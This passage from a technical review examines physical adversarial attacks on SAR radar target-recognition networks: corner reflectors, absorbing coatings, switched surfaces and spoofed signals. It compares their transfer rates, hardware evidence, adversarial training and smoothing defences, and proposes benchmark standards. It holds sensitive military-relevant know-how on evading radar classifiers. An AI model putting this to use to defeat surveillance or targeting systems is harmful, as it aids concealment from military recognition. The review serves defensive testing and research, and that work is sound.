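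The search may also get a poorer signal from some networks than from others. It estimates the effect of a group of triangles by changing their coefficients by about a thousandth, which changes a pixel's brightness by at most a quarter of a grey level out of 255. If the simulator rounds its images to whole grey levels, many of these changes are lost before the image reaches the network. A network whose output varies smoothly could then look more robust than it is, because the search has no reliable estimate of which direction to change the coefficients. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test with larger trial steps.

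Pixel attacks using true gradients, however, succeeded slightly more often on average against Transformers than against convolutional networks in a January 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues. They had full access to each network, and all the networks were trained on measured MSTAR images. PGD succeeded on an average of 76 percent of the images against the two Transformers and 72 percent against the six convolutional networks. Its success rate was 72.28 percent against a Vision Transformer, 79.70 percent against a Swin Transformer and 79.13 percent against a ResNet. The lowest rate was 60.27 percent, against the convolutional ConvNeXt. Their warping attack also succeeded more often against the Transformers, at 83 percent compared with 77 percent for the convolutional networks.

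Those attacks fitted a separate change to each image, while the surface attack needed one coating for all views, so both sets of results can be right. Still, they make it hard to argue that Transformers are robust radar classifiers in general. The difference in results more likely comes from the kind of change or the method used to find it.

The patch results support the same conclusion. Ruan and colleagues found that patches fooled the Transformers on 25 percent of the images and the convolutional networks on 23 percent, so the Transformers had no advantage. They were more robust only against the universal perturbation and the coating, both of which spread their effect over a large area. A Transformer compares distant parts of an image, so perhaps it can still recognise a vehicle when the brightness changes but the outline survives. Convolutional networks may depend more on local contrast.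 A researcher could test this by dimming the vehicles uniformly, without any adversarial search, and comparing how quickly each family loses accuracy.

Another explanation may be that perturbations do not transfer easily between convolutional networks and Transformers, though the evidence comes from research on ordinary photographs and concerns a different situation. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Spatial Adversarial Alignment* (2025) reports results for a momentum-based gradient attack that was apparently computed on a ResNet-50. The attack fooled other convolutional networks on 39 to 58 percent of the images, a Swin Transformer on 33.0 percent and a Vision Transformer on only 9.4 percent. The paper's alignment method raised the last figure to 24.3 percent, still well below the rates for the convolutional networks.

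This could account for the weak universal perturbations if Ruan and colleagues computed them on a convolutional network and then applied them to other models. It does not explain the T-72 results, because that search used the loss of the network under attack. The order found on photographs also does not hold for all radar images. In the transfer tests on measured SAR images described earlier, perturbations from a ResNet-18 fooled the Vision Transformer about twice as often as the Swin Transformer.

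Each comparison includes only two Transformers, and small differences in training can change a network's robustness considerably. The T-72 results justify testing more Transformers with a better search, but they are weak grounds for choosing a Transformer for its resistance to physical attacks.

### Transfer between networks

Lemeire and colleagues computed reflector arrangements on each of five convolutional networks and tested them on the others. Arrangements computed on AConvNet fooled AlexNet 76.9 percent of the time on average, compared with 69.1 percent for AConvNet itself. Arrangements computed on the other four networks were less successful against networks they had not been computed on. MobileNetV2 was the hardest to fool, whichever network the arrangements were computed on.

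An attack that fools another model more often than its own surrogate suggests that the other model is easy to fool. The SMGAA experiments support this, since a single scatterer fooled AlexNet most often and MobileNetV2 least often. AlexNet seems more sensitive than MobileNetV2 to added bright points in general. The random arrangements that fooled AConvNet on only 7.4 percent of the images would be a useful control here too, but Lemeire and colleagues report them only for AConvNet.

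In the same SMGAA experiments, PGD fooled MobileNetV2 on all 1,000 images with a change of less than one grey level per pixel, but fooled AConvNet on only 2.3 percent. The order reversed when the attack used one scatterer, which fooled MobileNetV2 39.5 percent of the time and AConvNet 60.4 percent. Anyone choosing a network for its resistance to pixel attacks could therefore choose the one that is easier to fool with an object.

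For surfaces, *SAR-PATT* gives as its main result an average success rate of 77.5 percent for attacks computed on VGG-16 and tested on five other convolutional networks. That rate is for altered scattering points, and it was 76.84 percent after the changes were transferred to the surface of the model. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and ShuffleNetV2 as the victim, only 3.79 percent of the attacks succeeded, both before and after the transfer. Attacks computed on ResNet-50 or MobileNetV2 never fooled VGG-16.

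Most of this spread comes from differences in the network attacked. Attacks built on other networks fooled VGG-16 on about 1 percent of the images, ShuffleNetV2 on about 14 percent, and the remaining four networks on 70 to 80 percent. VGG-16's average as a surrogate is raised by leaving out attacks on VGG-16 itself, a near-zero result that every other surrogate's average includes. On the four easily fooled networks alone, VGG-16 averages 90 percent and ShuffleNetV2 83 percent, so the best surrogate's lead is smaller than in the published averages.

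The published percentages are also consistent with image sets of different sizes for different surrogates, from 116 images for MobileNetV2 to 347 for ShuffleNetV2. If so, the 3.79 percent would be 5 images out of 132. If the sets contained different vehicles or views, some of the apparent differences between surrogates would come from the images instead of the networks.

Averaged over all the pairs, transfer was 52.9 percent for the altered scattering points and 53.7 percent for the surfaces, so turning the perturbation into a surface made almost no difference. This is some evidence against the idea that physical form makes an attack transfer better, although both stages used the same simulator.

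The SMGAA experiments allow a more direct comparison with pixel attacks. Three scatterers computed on one network fooled another on 25.7 percent of images on average, compared with 1.3 percent for PGD spread thinly over all the pixels. But PGD confined to a few pixels reached 44.3 percent, and the smooth speckle-variant attack 38.3 percent. The perturbations that transferred well were strong or smooth, whether or not they followed a scattering model. Attacks made of physical objects tend to be strong because faint ones would be lost in the imaging, and this may be why they transfer better than faint pixel perturbations.

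It is still largely unknown whether simulated physical attacks transfer from convolutional networks to Transformers. Lemeire and colleagues and *SAR-PATT* tested only convolutional networks. *SAR-AE-SFP* tested both families, but its surfaces may have transferred mainly because they dimmed the vehicle. Dimming would not explain transfer with bright reflectors, and the existing reflector arrangements could be tested on a Vision Transformer and a Swin Transformer without a new search.

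## What has been measured with real radars

Lemeire and colleagues state that "no attacks against SAR systems have been physically demonstrated". In context, they mean adversarial attacks on target recognition, not jamming in general. The statement is recent, since the revised paper cites a web page accessed on 6 October 2026. Other groups describe the literature similarly. Ruan and colleagues wrote in December 2024 that existing methods had failed to achieve a true three-dimensional attack. Dorje, Madden and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain Attacks*, note that studies of radar and remote sensing images typically alter pixels.

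Unpublished trials may exist. The US Air Force Office of Scientific Research funded the work of Lemeire and colleagues, who note that many operational SAR datasets are confidential. The published measurements each cover only one part of the chain, and they were made with different kinds of radar, often for other purposes.

### The echo of a metal reflector

The echo of a single trihedral is probably the best-supported part of these attacks, because Lemeire and colleagues cite agreement with measurements for their reflector model, which Polycarpou, Balanis and Birtcher published in 1995. Dihedrals have weaker support, because Rigling and Moses checked their formulas only against a simulation.

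The agreement may not extend to every detail of the newer simulation. The title of the 1995 paper names both physical optics, which computes the currents on the plates, and the method of equivalent currents, which adds diffraction at their edges. Lemeire and colleagues do not describe a calculation for edge diffraction. It makes little difference when a reflector directly faces the radar, but it probably matters more near the limits of the reflector's 90-degree opening, where the main return is weak.

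An attacker also needs to know how strong the reflector is compared with the vehicle. For square plates of width $a$, a standard formula gives the peak radar cross-section, the usual measure of how strongly an object reflects:

$$\sigma = \frac{12\pi a^4}{\lambda^2}$$

A 30 cm reflector has a calculated radar cross-section of about 310 square metres at 9.6 GHz. This figure can't be compared directly with the vehicles in MSTAR because the dataset's pixel scale is arbitrary, but a radar image of one such reflector next to one of the vehicles would allow the comparison.

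In *MetaWave*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of covering a reflector with absorbing material. They placed a trihedral, also 30 cm wide, four metres from a millimetre-wave radar, a type common in cars that uses wavelengths of roughly a centimetre or less. The radar recorded a clear peak at four metres, which disappeared once an absorbing tag covered the reflector. This supports the basic idea behind coating a vehicle, that an absorber can remove a strong return. The simulated coatings are much more complicated, with absorption that varies from one part of the hull to another.

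Four metres is also too close to represent a distant aircraft. For an object of width $D$, the incoming wave is approximately flat only beyond about $2D^2/\lambda$. If the radar worked at 24 GHz, one of the frequencies that Chen and colleagues discuss, that distance would be about 14 m for this reflector. The strength of the peak at four metres therefore can't simply be extrapolated to several kilometres.

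In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues designed tags in a simulator and tried them in 20 real environments. They report success rates of up to 97 percent against the radar's estimate of range, 96 percent against angle and 91 percent against speed. (The abstract presents these figures as the best results, the introduction as averages.) The designs evidently still worked when built as hardware, a step no one has yet tried with an attack on SAR recognition. But the attacks targeted estimates of an object's position and speed, so none of the success rates measures how often a neural network misidentified an object.

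*TileMask* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2023) uses passive reflection from simple geometric objects to attack neural networks that detect objects in car radar data. Its purpose is close to that of the reflector attacks on SAR. Because a car approaches along a road, the attacker can predict its viewing direction fairly well, which an attacker facing an aircraft may not be able to do.

### Simulated and measured images of the same vehicle

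Simulators also have to reproduce the vehicle itself, and the pairs of simulated and measured images in SAMPLE allow a direct check. *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) explains that the simulator treats the ground as a uniform rough surface, so the speckle and brightness of the ground differ noticeably from those in the measured images. The ResNet-18 that Peng and colleagues trained on simulated images recognised only about two thirds of the measured ones, so differences between the two sets do matter to a network, but this result doesn't separate the effect of the ground from that of the vehicle.

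SAMPLE probably understates the errors to expect in the field. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that SAMPLE's creators used detailed information about the real vehicles to make the simulated images as close as possible to the measured ones. They also shifted the measured images to put the targets exactly where they were in the simulated ones. This alignment is hard to do without paired simulated and measured images, because the radar sees only part of each vehicle.

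*Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) adds that a vehicle in operational use may differ from the 3D model used for training. MSTAR includes three variants each of the BMP-2 and the T-72, but SAMPLE has no variants of any vehicle. SAMPLE therefore can't be used to measure how much less accurate a simulated image is when the real tank carries different equipment.

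The pairs also contain only ordinary vehicles, without adversarial reflectors or coatings. What an attacker needs to predict is the change caused by an object,

$$\Delta = |O(S+s)| - |O(S)|$$

and SAMPLE tests only the second term. A simulator might get the vehicle slightly wrong and still predict the change well. It might also get the vehicle right and miss the extra echoes that bounce between the hull and a new reflector. A few measured images of the same vehicle with and without a reflector would be better evidence for the simulated attacks than another thousand pairs of ordinary vehicles.

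### False signals

Dorje and colleagues came closest to a measured attack on synthetic-aperture imaging. They studied the kind of short-range imaging that airports use to screen passengers. A motorised stage moved a small 76 to 81 GHz radar through 31,250 positions on a square 25 cm wide, about 23 cm from the target. A second radar near the target transmitted the attack signal.

To isolate that signal, they recorded once with the second radar silent and once with it transmitting, then subtracted the first recording from the second. In their published example, the attack adds a second peak to the spectrum of the signal received by the first radar, which would interpret the peak as an object at another distance.

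The false images came from simulation. At each position of the scan, the simulated attacker sends a signal whose amplitude and phase are computed to make the reconstructed image resemble a picture he has chosen. Dorje and colleagues tested this on ten reconstruction algorithms, five classical and five learned, and could make the target vanish or replace it with another. They report that hiding the target still worked against the classical algorithms when the attacker's power was limited to a tenth of the radar's. Their figures clearly support this for three of the five. The learned algorithms produced images closer to the true scene than to the attacker's blank one.

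Three of the learned algorithms worked only on simulated data and could not process the measured recordings, which weakens that last comparison. All ten algorithms reconstruct images, and the study did not test whether a classifier would misidentify the objects in those images.

Making a target vanish with a weak signal requires cancelling its echo, which means controlling the signal's phase. The simulation assumes that the attacker knows the radar's waveform, timing and received signal, and transmits in step with it. Dorje and colleagues write that today's cheap millimetre-wave hardware does not support such synchronisation, so the attack cannot currently be tested entirely in hardware. Even recording a usable attack signal often took many attempts. When they subtracted the two recordings, they also fitted a time shift and a scale factor afterwards, which an attacker could not do during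 a scan.

In another simulation, the attacker's signal had random amplitudes and phases and ten times the radar's power. The reconstructed images were blank or nearly blank, at least with the classical algorithms. A strong signal can evidently ruin an image without precise phase control, although this is easier than getting a classifier to label one vehicle as another.

Seen from the target, the scan covers about 57 degrees, compared with three degrees for an MSTAR image, and the radar is some 20,000 times closer than an aircraft would be. Greater distance would give the transmitter a power advantage, because its signal travels only one way and so weakens less than an echo, but phase would be harder to control. In the five-second pass described earlier, the aircraft is 1.6 m further from the target at either end than in the middle, and a signal meant to cancel an echo would have to follow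 this change to within a few millimetres.

Hardware attacks on car radars have progressed further because they can succeed with less precision. In *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing*, Ordean and Garcia (2022) used off-the-shelf equipment to make real 77 GHz car radars detect moving objects that did not exist, and added noise to hide real ones. They also tested a weaker, fully wireless attacker whose transmitter was not synchronised with the radar. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) describes MadRadar, a framework that can estimate an unknown car radar's operating parameters in real time. If something similar worked for SAR, an attacker would not need to know the radar's specifications in advance.

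A car radar can report an object after a short burst of pulses, whereas a false point in a SAR image has to stay in phase over thousands of pulses. The false point must also change how the network classifies a vehicle that is still visible in the image. Deceiving a car radar is therefore good evidence that false echoes can reach a receiver and be mistaken for real ones, but only weak evidence that SAR classifiers can be fooled.

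### A switched surface and a learned classifier

Ruan and colleagues cite earlier research on switched surfaces that modulate a target's appearance in SAR images, and on deceptive signals used against satellites. Testing either technique with a real radar would be useful even without a neural network, because the measurements could show whether the false points appear at the positions calculated from the formulas.

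Kortz, Natarajkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes*, did fool a learned classifier with a real switched surface, but the system they attacked uses Wi-Fi signals to sense what people in a room are doing. A Wi-Fi receiver measures how radio waves reach it through the room, and software can infer from these measurements whether somebody is walking or breathing. The attacker's surface is a grid of small reflectors, each of which can reverse the phase of its reflection, as in the simplest phase-switched screen. In an otherwise empty room, the receiver measures

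$$H = H_{room} + \sum_l r_l H_l, \qquad r_l = \pm 1$$

where $H_{room}$ is the signal path through the room and $H_l$ is the path by way of reflector $l$. This is the same kind of addition as in the SAR equations. The attacker takes a recording of a real event, such as a person walking, and searches for a sequence of settings that reproduces it when nobody is there.

A classifier trained only on genuine recordings labeled the imitations as the intended activity in 58 percent of cases, compared with 20 percent by chance. The attacker could not read the receiver's measurements and had to estimate the surface's effect with an eavesdropping antenna. This criterion for success is stricter than the one in most of the SAR studies, which count any wrong answer as a success.

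Kortz and colleagues explain that a successful imitation would deceive even an ideal classifier, because the measurement itself matches a real event. The experiment therefore does not show a small change exploiting a weakness in a network. The equivalent in SAR would be to make an empty field look like a tank, and a network that reported a tank would be responding correctly to its input.

Calibration is also easier for the attacker in a room, because the transmitter, receiver and walls stay still while he learns how each setting of the surface changes the signal. With an airborne radar, the path to every element changes from pulse to pulse, and the attacker may get only one pass. Kortz and colleagues found that the difficulty depends on the receiver's noise and on how many measured values the surface must reproduce together. With the settings used earlier for MSTAR, a single image has 7,225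 complex coefficients, though an attack that needs only a wrong answer would not have to control all of them.

### Measured, simulated or assumed

The table lists the links in the chain from the vehicle to the network's output, in order. A dash means that none of the hardware experiments above tested that link.

| Link | Status in the SAR attack studies | Closest hardware evidence |
|---|---|---|
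| Image of the unaltered vehicle | Measured in MSTAR, simulated in the surface attacks | MSTAR and SAMPLE |
| Echo of a single trihedral | Simulated | Measurements of real reflectors, cited by Lemeire and colleagues |
| Brightness of the reflector relative to the vehicle | Assumed | – |
| Blocking and bounces between reflector and vehicle | Assumed to be negligible | – |
| Echo of a coated surface | Simulated | One covered reflector at four metres (Chen and colleagues) |
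| Signal from a switched surface | Simulated | Wi-Fi sensing (Kortz and colleagues) |
| Signal from a transmitter | Simulated | False targets in short-range radars (Dorje and colleagues; Ordean and Garcia) |
| Phase of a device's signal relative to the vehicle's echo | Assumed to be controllable | – |
| Focusing of the altered echo | Simulated, or replaced by a direct image simulation | – |
| Network's answer | Real networks, tested on images with simulated changes | A Wi-Fi activity classifier (Kortz and colleagues) |
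| The whole chain in one experiment | Not demonstrated, according to Lemeire and colleagues | – |

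## Using physical attacks to test and strengthen recognition models

A simulated attack can be useful even if nobody has tested it with a real radar. If adding one bright point of plausible strength to an image changes a network's classification, the network depends on details that an ordinary metal object might disturb. Its developers can look for such weaknesses before an adversary does and train the network on the images it got wrong.

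Common pixel attacks can fail to reveal these weaknesses. AConvNet, for example, resisted the faint PGD perturbations of Peng and colleagues but was among the easiest networks to fool with one modelled scatterer. LAVAN, a method for building visible patches for photographs, fooled it on only 2.9 percent of the images, although its patch was not constrained to match the scatterers in strength. Pixel attacks can reveal the weakness if their changes are smooth and large, as the speckle-variant attack did when it fooled the same network on 80.2 percent of the images. But a developer who finds a harmful scatterer also knows roughly what kind of object could fool the network.

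Peng and colleagues suggest using attacks to measure which classes a network treats as similar, which is hard for a non-expert to judge from radar images. Across various attacks and networks, most of the altered images of the D7 bulldozer were misclassified as the ZIL-131 truck, the ZSU-234 or the T-62 tank.

### Training on attacked images

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the network throughout its training and teaches it the correct class of each attacked image. If $w$ stands for the network's weights and $\Delta$ for the changes the attacker may make, training looks for

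$$\min_w\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L\big(f_w(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

In adversarial training, the inner search finds a change to each image that increases the model's error, and the outer search adjusts the weights to reduce that error. The developer has to choose $\Delta$, the set of allowed changes, which can contain all faint pixel patterns, as in training with PGD, or the computed images of a few scatterers.

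Peng and colleagues compared these two choices on AConvNet. Running their full scatterer attack on every training image would have taken a lot of computation, so they used a reduced version with three scatterers, one random proposal instead of a hundred, and 20 rounds of search instead of 90. For PGD, they let each pixel change by up to 4 grey levels. The table gives the accuracy of the resulting networks in percent.

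| Test images | Ordinary training | Training on scatterers | Training on PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.1 | 97.4 | 96.5 |
| One scatterer | 39.6 | 80.8 | 39.3 |
| Two scatterers | 17.6 | 62.5 | 19.3 |
| Three scatterers | 8.1 | 46.3 | 10.9 |
| PGD | 41.9 | 13.4 | 86.5 |

Training on scatterers raised accuracy by an average of 41 percentage points across the three scatterer tests, while training on PGD raised it by just over one. Both slightly reduced accuracy on unaltered images. If the row for unaltered images covers the whole test set of 2,425 images, as the 98.1 percent suggests, training on scatterers added about 17 errors and training on PGD about 39. The other rows use the 1,000 images that all eight ordinary networks had classified correctly. Accuracy under attack would probably be lower on the whole test set, which includes harder images.

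The test attack was much stronger than the training attack, which makes the gain more convincing. The attacker also seems to have had the defended network's weights. Peng and colleagues don't say they reran the attacks on each newly trained network, but PGD perturbations computed on the ordinary network are unlikely to have reduced the scatterer-trained network's accuracy to 13.4 percent.

The experiment did not include a network trained on random scatterers. With one proposal and 20 rounds, the search may often have stopped close to its random starting point, leaving the scatterers in many training images hardly optimised. Random scatterers take almost no computation to generate, and they might have produced a good part of the 41-point gain. The training and test scatterers also shared the same formula, brightness limit and addition of magnitudes, so the gain may not extend to a real reflector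 that is brighter than the vehicle or blocks part of it.

The defended network still misclassified more than half of the images with three scatterers. Its average confidence in the wrong class was 80.7 percent, down from 91.0 percent for the ordinary network but still too high for an operator to rely on low confidence as a warning.

### Why pixel robustness does not cover scatterers

PGD training had made the network robust to changes of up to 4 grey levels at each of 7,744 pixels. One scatterer typically changes about 50 pixels by around a hundred levels each. Whether this is larger than the biggest PGD change depends on the measure. Averaged over the image, the scatterer's change is about a fifth as large, but its Euclidean size is twice as large (2.87 against 1.38, with pixel values between 0 and 1), and its largest change to a single pixel is at least 25 times as large.

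A rough estimate shows where PGD training fails to protect a network against an added scatterer. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss at pixel $i$. PGD can raise the loss by about $4\sum_i |g_i|$, summed over the whole image, while a scatterer raises it by about $100\sum_i g_i$ over its own 50 pixels. If every pixel had the same influence, PGD would do about six times as much harm, and a network that withstood PGD would easily withstand the scatterer. But the attacker looks for the most sensitive place and needs one where the pixels have about six times the average influence. Such a place can remain after PGD training because it contributes little to the total.

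The estimate also assumes that the loss keeps rising linearly, which is doubtful for a change of a hundred grey levels. PGD training never uses examples with pixel changes that large.

Training on scatterers did not protect against PGD either, and accuracy under that attack fell from 41.9 to 13.4 percent, a drop that Peng and colleagues do not discuss. Perhaps the network learned to give less weight to isolated bright points and more to fainter features spread over the vehicle, which PGD can change all at once. Training on both kinds of attack might help, but the team did not try it.

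These results suggest that a common definition of robustness is too narrow to cover an attacker in the field. *ARMOR* (2026), which designs SAR classifiers together with the hardware they run on, defines robustness as accuracy under PGD with a stated limit. By that definition, the PGD-trained AConvNet is the most robust of the three classifiers, yet three scatterers fool it on almost nine images in ten. *ARMOR* also notes that adversarial training often requires a wider or deeper network, which takes more computation to run, and this matters on board an aircraft or satellite.

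In *Learning Robust Representations for Automatic Target Recognition*, Goodwin, Brown and colleagues (2018) simulated radar echoes from four simple shapes, such as cones and cylinders. They perturbed the complex signal before focusing it into an image. This kept the perturbation within the radar's band, but a physical object might not be able to produce it. Training on these signals lowered accuracy from 89.6 to 87.1 percent.

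To measure robustness, Goodwin and colleagues used DeepFool to find the smallest pixel change that fooled each trained network. The average magnitude of this change rose from 2.01 to 2.13 percent of the image's magnitude, an increase about as large as the uncertainty reported for each figure. Because they trained on changes to the signal but tested on changes to pixels, the experiment provides little evidence of how well the network had learned to resist the perturbations it trained on.

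They also tried to make the learned features reflect the target's geometry by drawing together the features of targets of the same class with similar sizes and headings. This raised accuracy to 92.1 percent without adversarial training, but increased the robustness score only to 2.04 percent, so features that improve recognition are evidently not always much harder to attack.

### Voting over synthesised views

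*Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (Brignac, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that alters the classifier's input and leaves the classifier unchanged. A generative model takes a possibly attacked image and the direction from which the radar recorded it, builds an internal three-dimensional representation of the target, and generates images of how the target might look to the radar from other directions. The classifier labels each of these synthetic views, and a majority vote determines the final label. The views should preserve the vehicle but remove the perturbation.

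Brignac and colleagues compared this with randomised smoothing, in which the classifier labels many copies of the image, each with random noise added, and the most common label is used. The table gives some of their results as accuracy in percent. The noise column uses 100 copies and the weakest noise they tried, about half a grey level.

| Attack | No defence | Vote over noisy copies | One synthetic view | Vote over ten synthetic views |
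|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.00 | 99.45 | 85.09 | 94.72 |
| PGD, 0.5 grey levels | 7.07 | 11.45 | 84.72 | 94.18 |
| PGD, 1.3 grey levels | 0.00 | 0.00 | 82.36 | 94.18 |
| One scatterer (SMGAA) | 53.94 | 60.27 | 81.45 | 91.63 |
| One scatterer on the vehicle (OTSA) | 59.19 | 62.91 | 82.45 | 90.90 |
| Three scatterers on the vehicle (OTSA) | 30.51 | 27.64 | 75.27 | 85.63 |

The PGD pixel attack barely affected the vote over ten synthetic views, but three scatterers on the vehicle lowered the vote's accuracy by 9 points, a weakness that tests with pixel attacks alone would have missed. The generator apparently removes faint pixel patterns but carries part of a strong scatterer's effect into the synthetic views.

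The success against PGD is less impressive than it looks, because ordinary smoothing filters removed most perturbations of this size in tests by Peng and colleagues. A filter needs much less computation than a generative model and should have been included in the comparison.

The undefended results are also puzzling. Accuracy on unaltered images rose from 90.00 to 99.45 percent with noise of half a grey level, but such weak noise can hardly correct nearly all of a network's errors. A difference in the networks or the image preparation seems more likely. With noise of about 2.6 levels, accuracy fell to 28.91 percent, whereas the eight networks of Peng and colleagues still recognised four fifths of the images, on average, after an attack and noise of the same strength. Randomised smoothing would have been a stronger baseline with a classifier trained on noisy images.

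The number of images is also unclear. The paper describes 500, but nearly all the percentages for the two defences are consistent with a total of 550. The undefended results under attack are consistent with 495, which is 90 percent of 550, so that column probably leaves out images the network had already got wrong. The difference is too small to overturn the result, but the columns don't measure quite the same thing.

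When the network was undefended, one SMGAA scatterer, which may lie in the shadow, fooled it on 46.1 percent of the images. One OTSA scatterer, which must stay on the vehicle, fooled it on 40.8 percent. On this network at least, requiring the scatterer to stay on the vehicle lowered the success rate by only about five percentage points.

These attackers didn't know about the defence and computed their perturbations against the classifier alone. Brignac and colleagues leave an attacker who also knows the generator to future work. Such an attacker could search for scatterers that make the generator produce images of the wrong vehicle. One image doesn't show the far side of a vehicle, so the generator has to fill it in from what it learned in training. This partly determines which vehicle it generates, so one mistake could make all ten votes wrong.

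Real images from several passes would avoid this dependence on a generator. A vote among the network's answers for those images should work well against a reflector fitted to one viewing direction, but it might not defeat the four-reflector arrangements of Lemeire and colleagues, which fooled the network on 69.1 percent of views. The correct class would have about 31 percent of the votes, so it could win only if the wrong answers were divided among at least three classes. Lemeire and colleagues don't report how the wrong answers were divided.

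Another option is to look for the added object directly. Peng and colleagues recommend examining strong scattering centres carefully wherever an attack is possible, but they did not build a detector. An attacker who knew about such a detector could choose a reflector about as bright as the vehicle's own corners, so the detector could not identify it by brightness alone.

### What a sound test needs

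An attack report should state what the attacker knows about the network, the radar and the viewing direction, and whether he already has the image. It should also give the number, size, strength and permitted positions of his objects. When a defence is tested, the attacker must be able to rerun his search against the complete system, including any filter, generator or vote.

Every optimised attack needs a control that uses the same objects without optimisation. The control for reflectors places them at random positions with sensible orientations, and the control for coatings is a uniform coating that weakens the total echo by the same amount as the optimised one. If randomly placed reflectors often fool a network, the developer has found a weakness that ordinary metal objects near a vehicle could trigger without any adversary.

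Researchers should also test the attack from viewing directions far from those used to design it. MSTAR allows a stricter test of this than any described so far. Lemeire and colleagues list MSTAR images of the 2S1, the BRDM-2 and the ZSU-234 at incidence angles of 45, 60, 73 and 75 degrees. Researchers could optimise an arrangement at 73 and 75 degrees and test it at 45 and 60.

The perturbation should pass through the whole imaging chain, to address the objection of Ruan and colleagues to "pseudo-physical" attacks on finished images. This is easier with MSTAR than the literature suggests, because the files contain complex values, as Brignac and colleagues note. A researcher can therefore add the complex image of a reflector before taking the magnitude. The right phase between reflector and vehicle is unknown, but repeating the test with many random phases would show how much the phase matters.

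Finally, the report should give the accuracy without an attack and the number of independent trials. For a fooling rate near 50 percent, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 independent images and 8 with 36. Views of one vehicle with the same reflectors are not independent, so thousands of images can be equivalent to a small independent sample.

The table applies these requirements to two results reported earlier.

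| Requirement | Three scatterers, 87.2% (Peng and colleagues) | Four reflectors, 69.1% (Lemeire and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge | Network, viewing direction and recorded image | Network and radar settings, but not the viewing direction |
| Physical limits | No scatterer brighter than the vehicle's brightest point; positions in shadow allowed | Trihedrals 30 cm wide; the vehicle never blocks them |
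| Control without optimisation | None reported | 7.4%, but with random tilts |
| Unseen viewing directions | Not tested | Tested, within a few degrees of those used in the search |
| Imaging chain | Scattering formula and Fourier transform; magnitudes added | Simulated echo, then focusing; type of addition unclear |
| Accuracy without attack | 96.3 to 98.1%, but only correctly classified images attacked | 99.6%, with the network's training images among those attacked |
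| Independent trials | 1,000 images, with a new search for each | Ten vehicles, one arrangement each |

Neither result meets every requirement. A developer can learn more about an attacker in the field from the lower rate, because one arrangement had to work from many directions and there was at least a partial control.

### Whether fooling rates can rank attacks

Lemeire and colleagues decline to rank physical attacks by fooling rate because the attacks have no common perturbation limit. They call such a comparison "a fundamental methodological mismatch".

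Peng and colleagues compare attacks, but their results still support this argument. Allowing a scatterer to exceed the vehicle's peak brightness by half a decibel raised the average fooling rate by 23 points, more than many published differences between methods.

The ranking of the attacks also depends on how their sizes are matched. When Peng and colleagues matched PGD to three scatterers by average change per pixel, the scatterers led by 33 points. When they instead matched the speckle-variant attack to the three scatterers by Euclidean size, the scatterers led by less than 2 points. With only one scatterer, the speckle-variant attack led by 26 points.

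Unless researchers compare physical attacks, they cannot tell whether a new one improves on the last. A shared benchmark would solve much of this problem. It could standardize the radar settings, the networks, the viewing directions and a small catalogue of objects with known echoes. Each research group would submit the positions and orientations of its objects, and common software would compute the images. Reporting separate fooling rates for one, two, four and eight objects would show how an attack's success depends on the number of objects the attacker can place.

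Researchers would have to guard against attacks that exploit errors in the shared simulator. For example, if the simulator ignored blocking by the hull, a search could choose a reflector position behind it that a real radar signal would not reach. Measured images of a few vehicles with and without reflectors would help find such errors. Keeping some networks and viewing directions secret would make it harder to tune an attack to the benchmark.

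### The weaknesses of MSTAR

MSTAR has many views of each vehicle, but it would be a poor basis for this benchmark on its own because it is about three decades old and has only ten classes. A network may be able to tell these ten apart without having learned the details that distinguish one modern vehicle from another.

The MSTAR images also have a single polarisation, so a defence that compares echoes in several polarisations, for instance to distinguish a corner reflector from part of a vehicle, can't use them. For seven of the ten classes, the version Lemeire and colleagues used has only two incidence angles, two degrees apart. But MSTAR includes variants of a few vehicles, so a researcher could at least compute reflector positions for one T-72 and test them on another.

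The background is the most serious problem for a test of robustness. All the images of a class show the same scene, so each vehicle appears only on its own patch of ground. If the patches differ in roughness or brightness, the network can learn to recognise the ground instead of the vehicle, which would explain the reliance on the background that Zhang and colleagues suspect.

A network that relies on the grass around a vehicle can look robust to changes on the vehicle itself. It may also give a wrong answer when a reflector's sidelobes or shadow alter the grass in the image, and the experimenter may mistakenly conclude that the attack disrupted its recognition of the vehicle.

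Two simple tests without an adversary would help separate these cases. In one, the researcher removes the vehicle and its shadow from each image and checks how often the network still names the right class. With ten equally common classes, guessing would be right 10 percent of the time, so a much higher score would mean that the network can identify the class from the ground alone. In the other, the researcher transplants each vehicle onto the ground from an image of another class. If accuracy falls sharply there, the network's fooling rates on the original images are weak evidence of how it would respond to the same reflectors in a different field.
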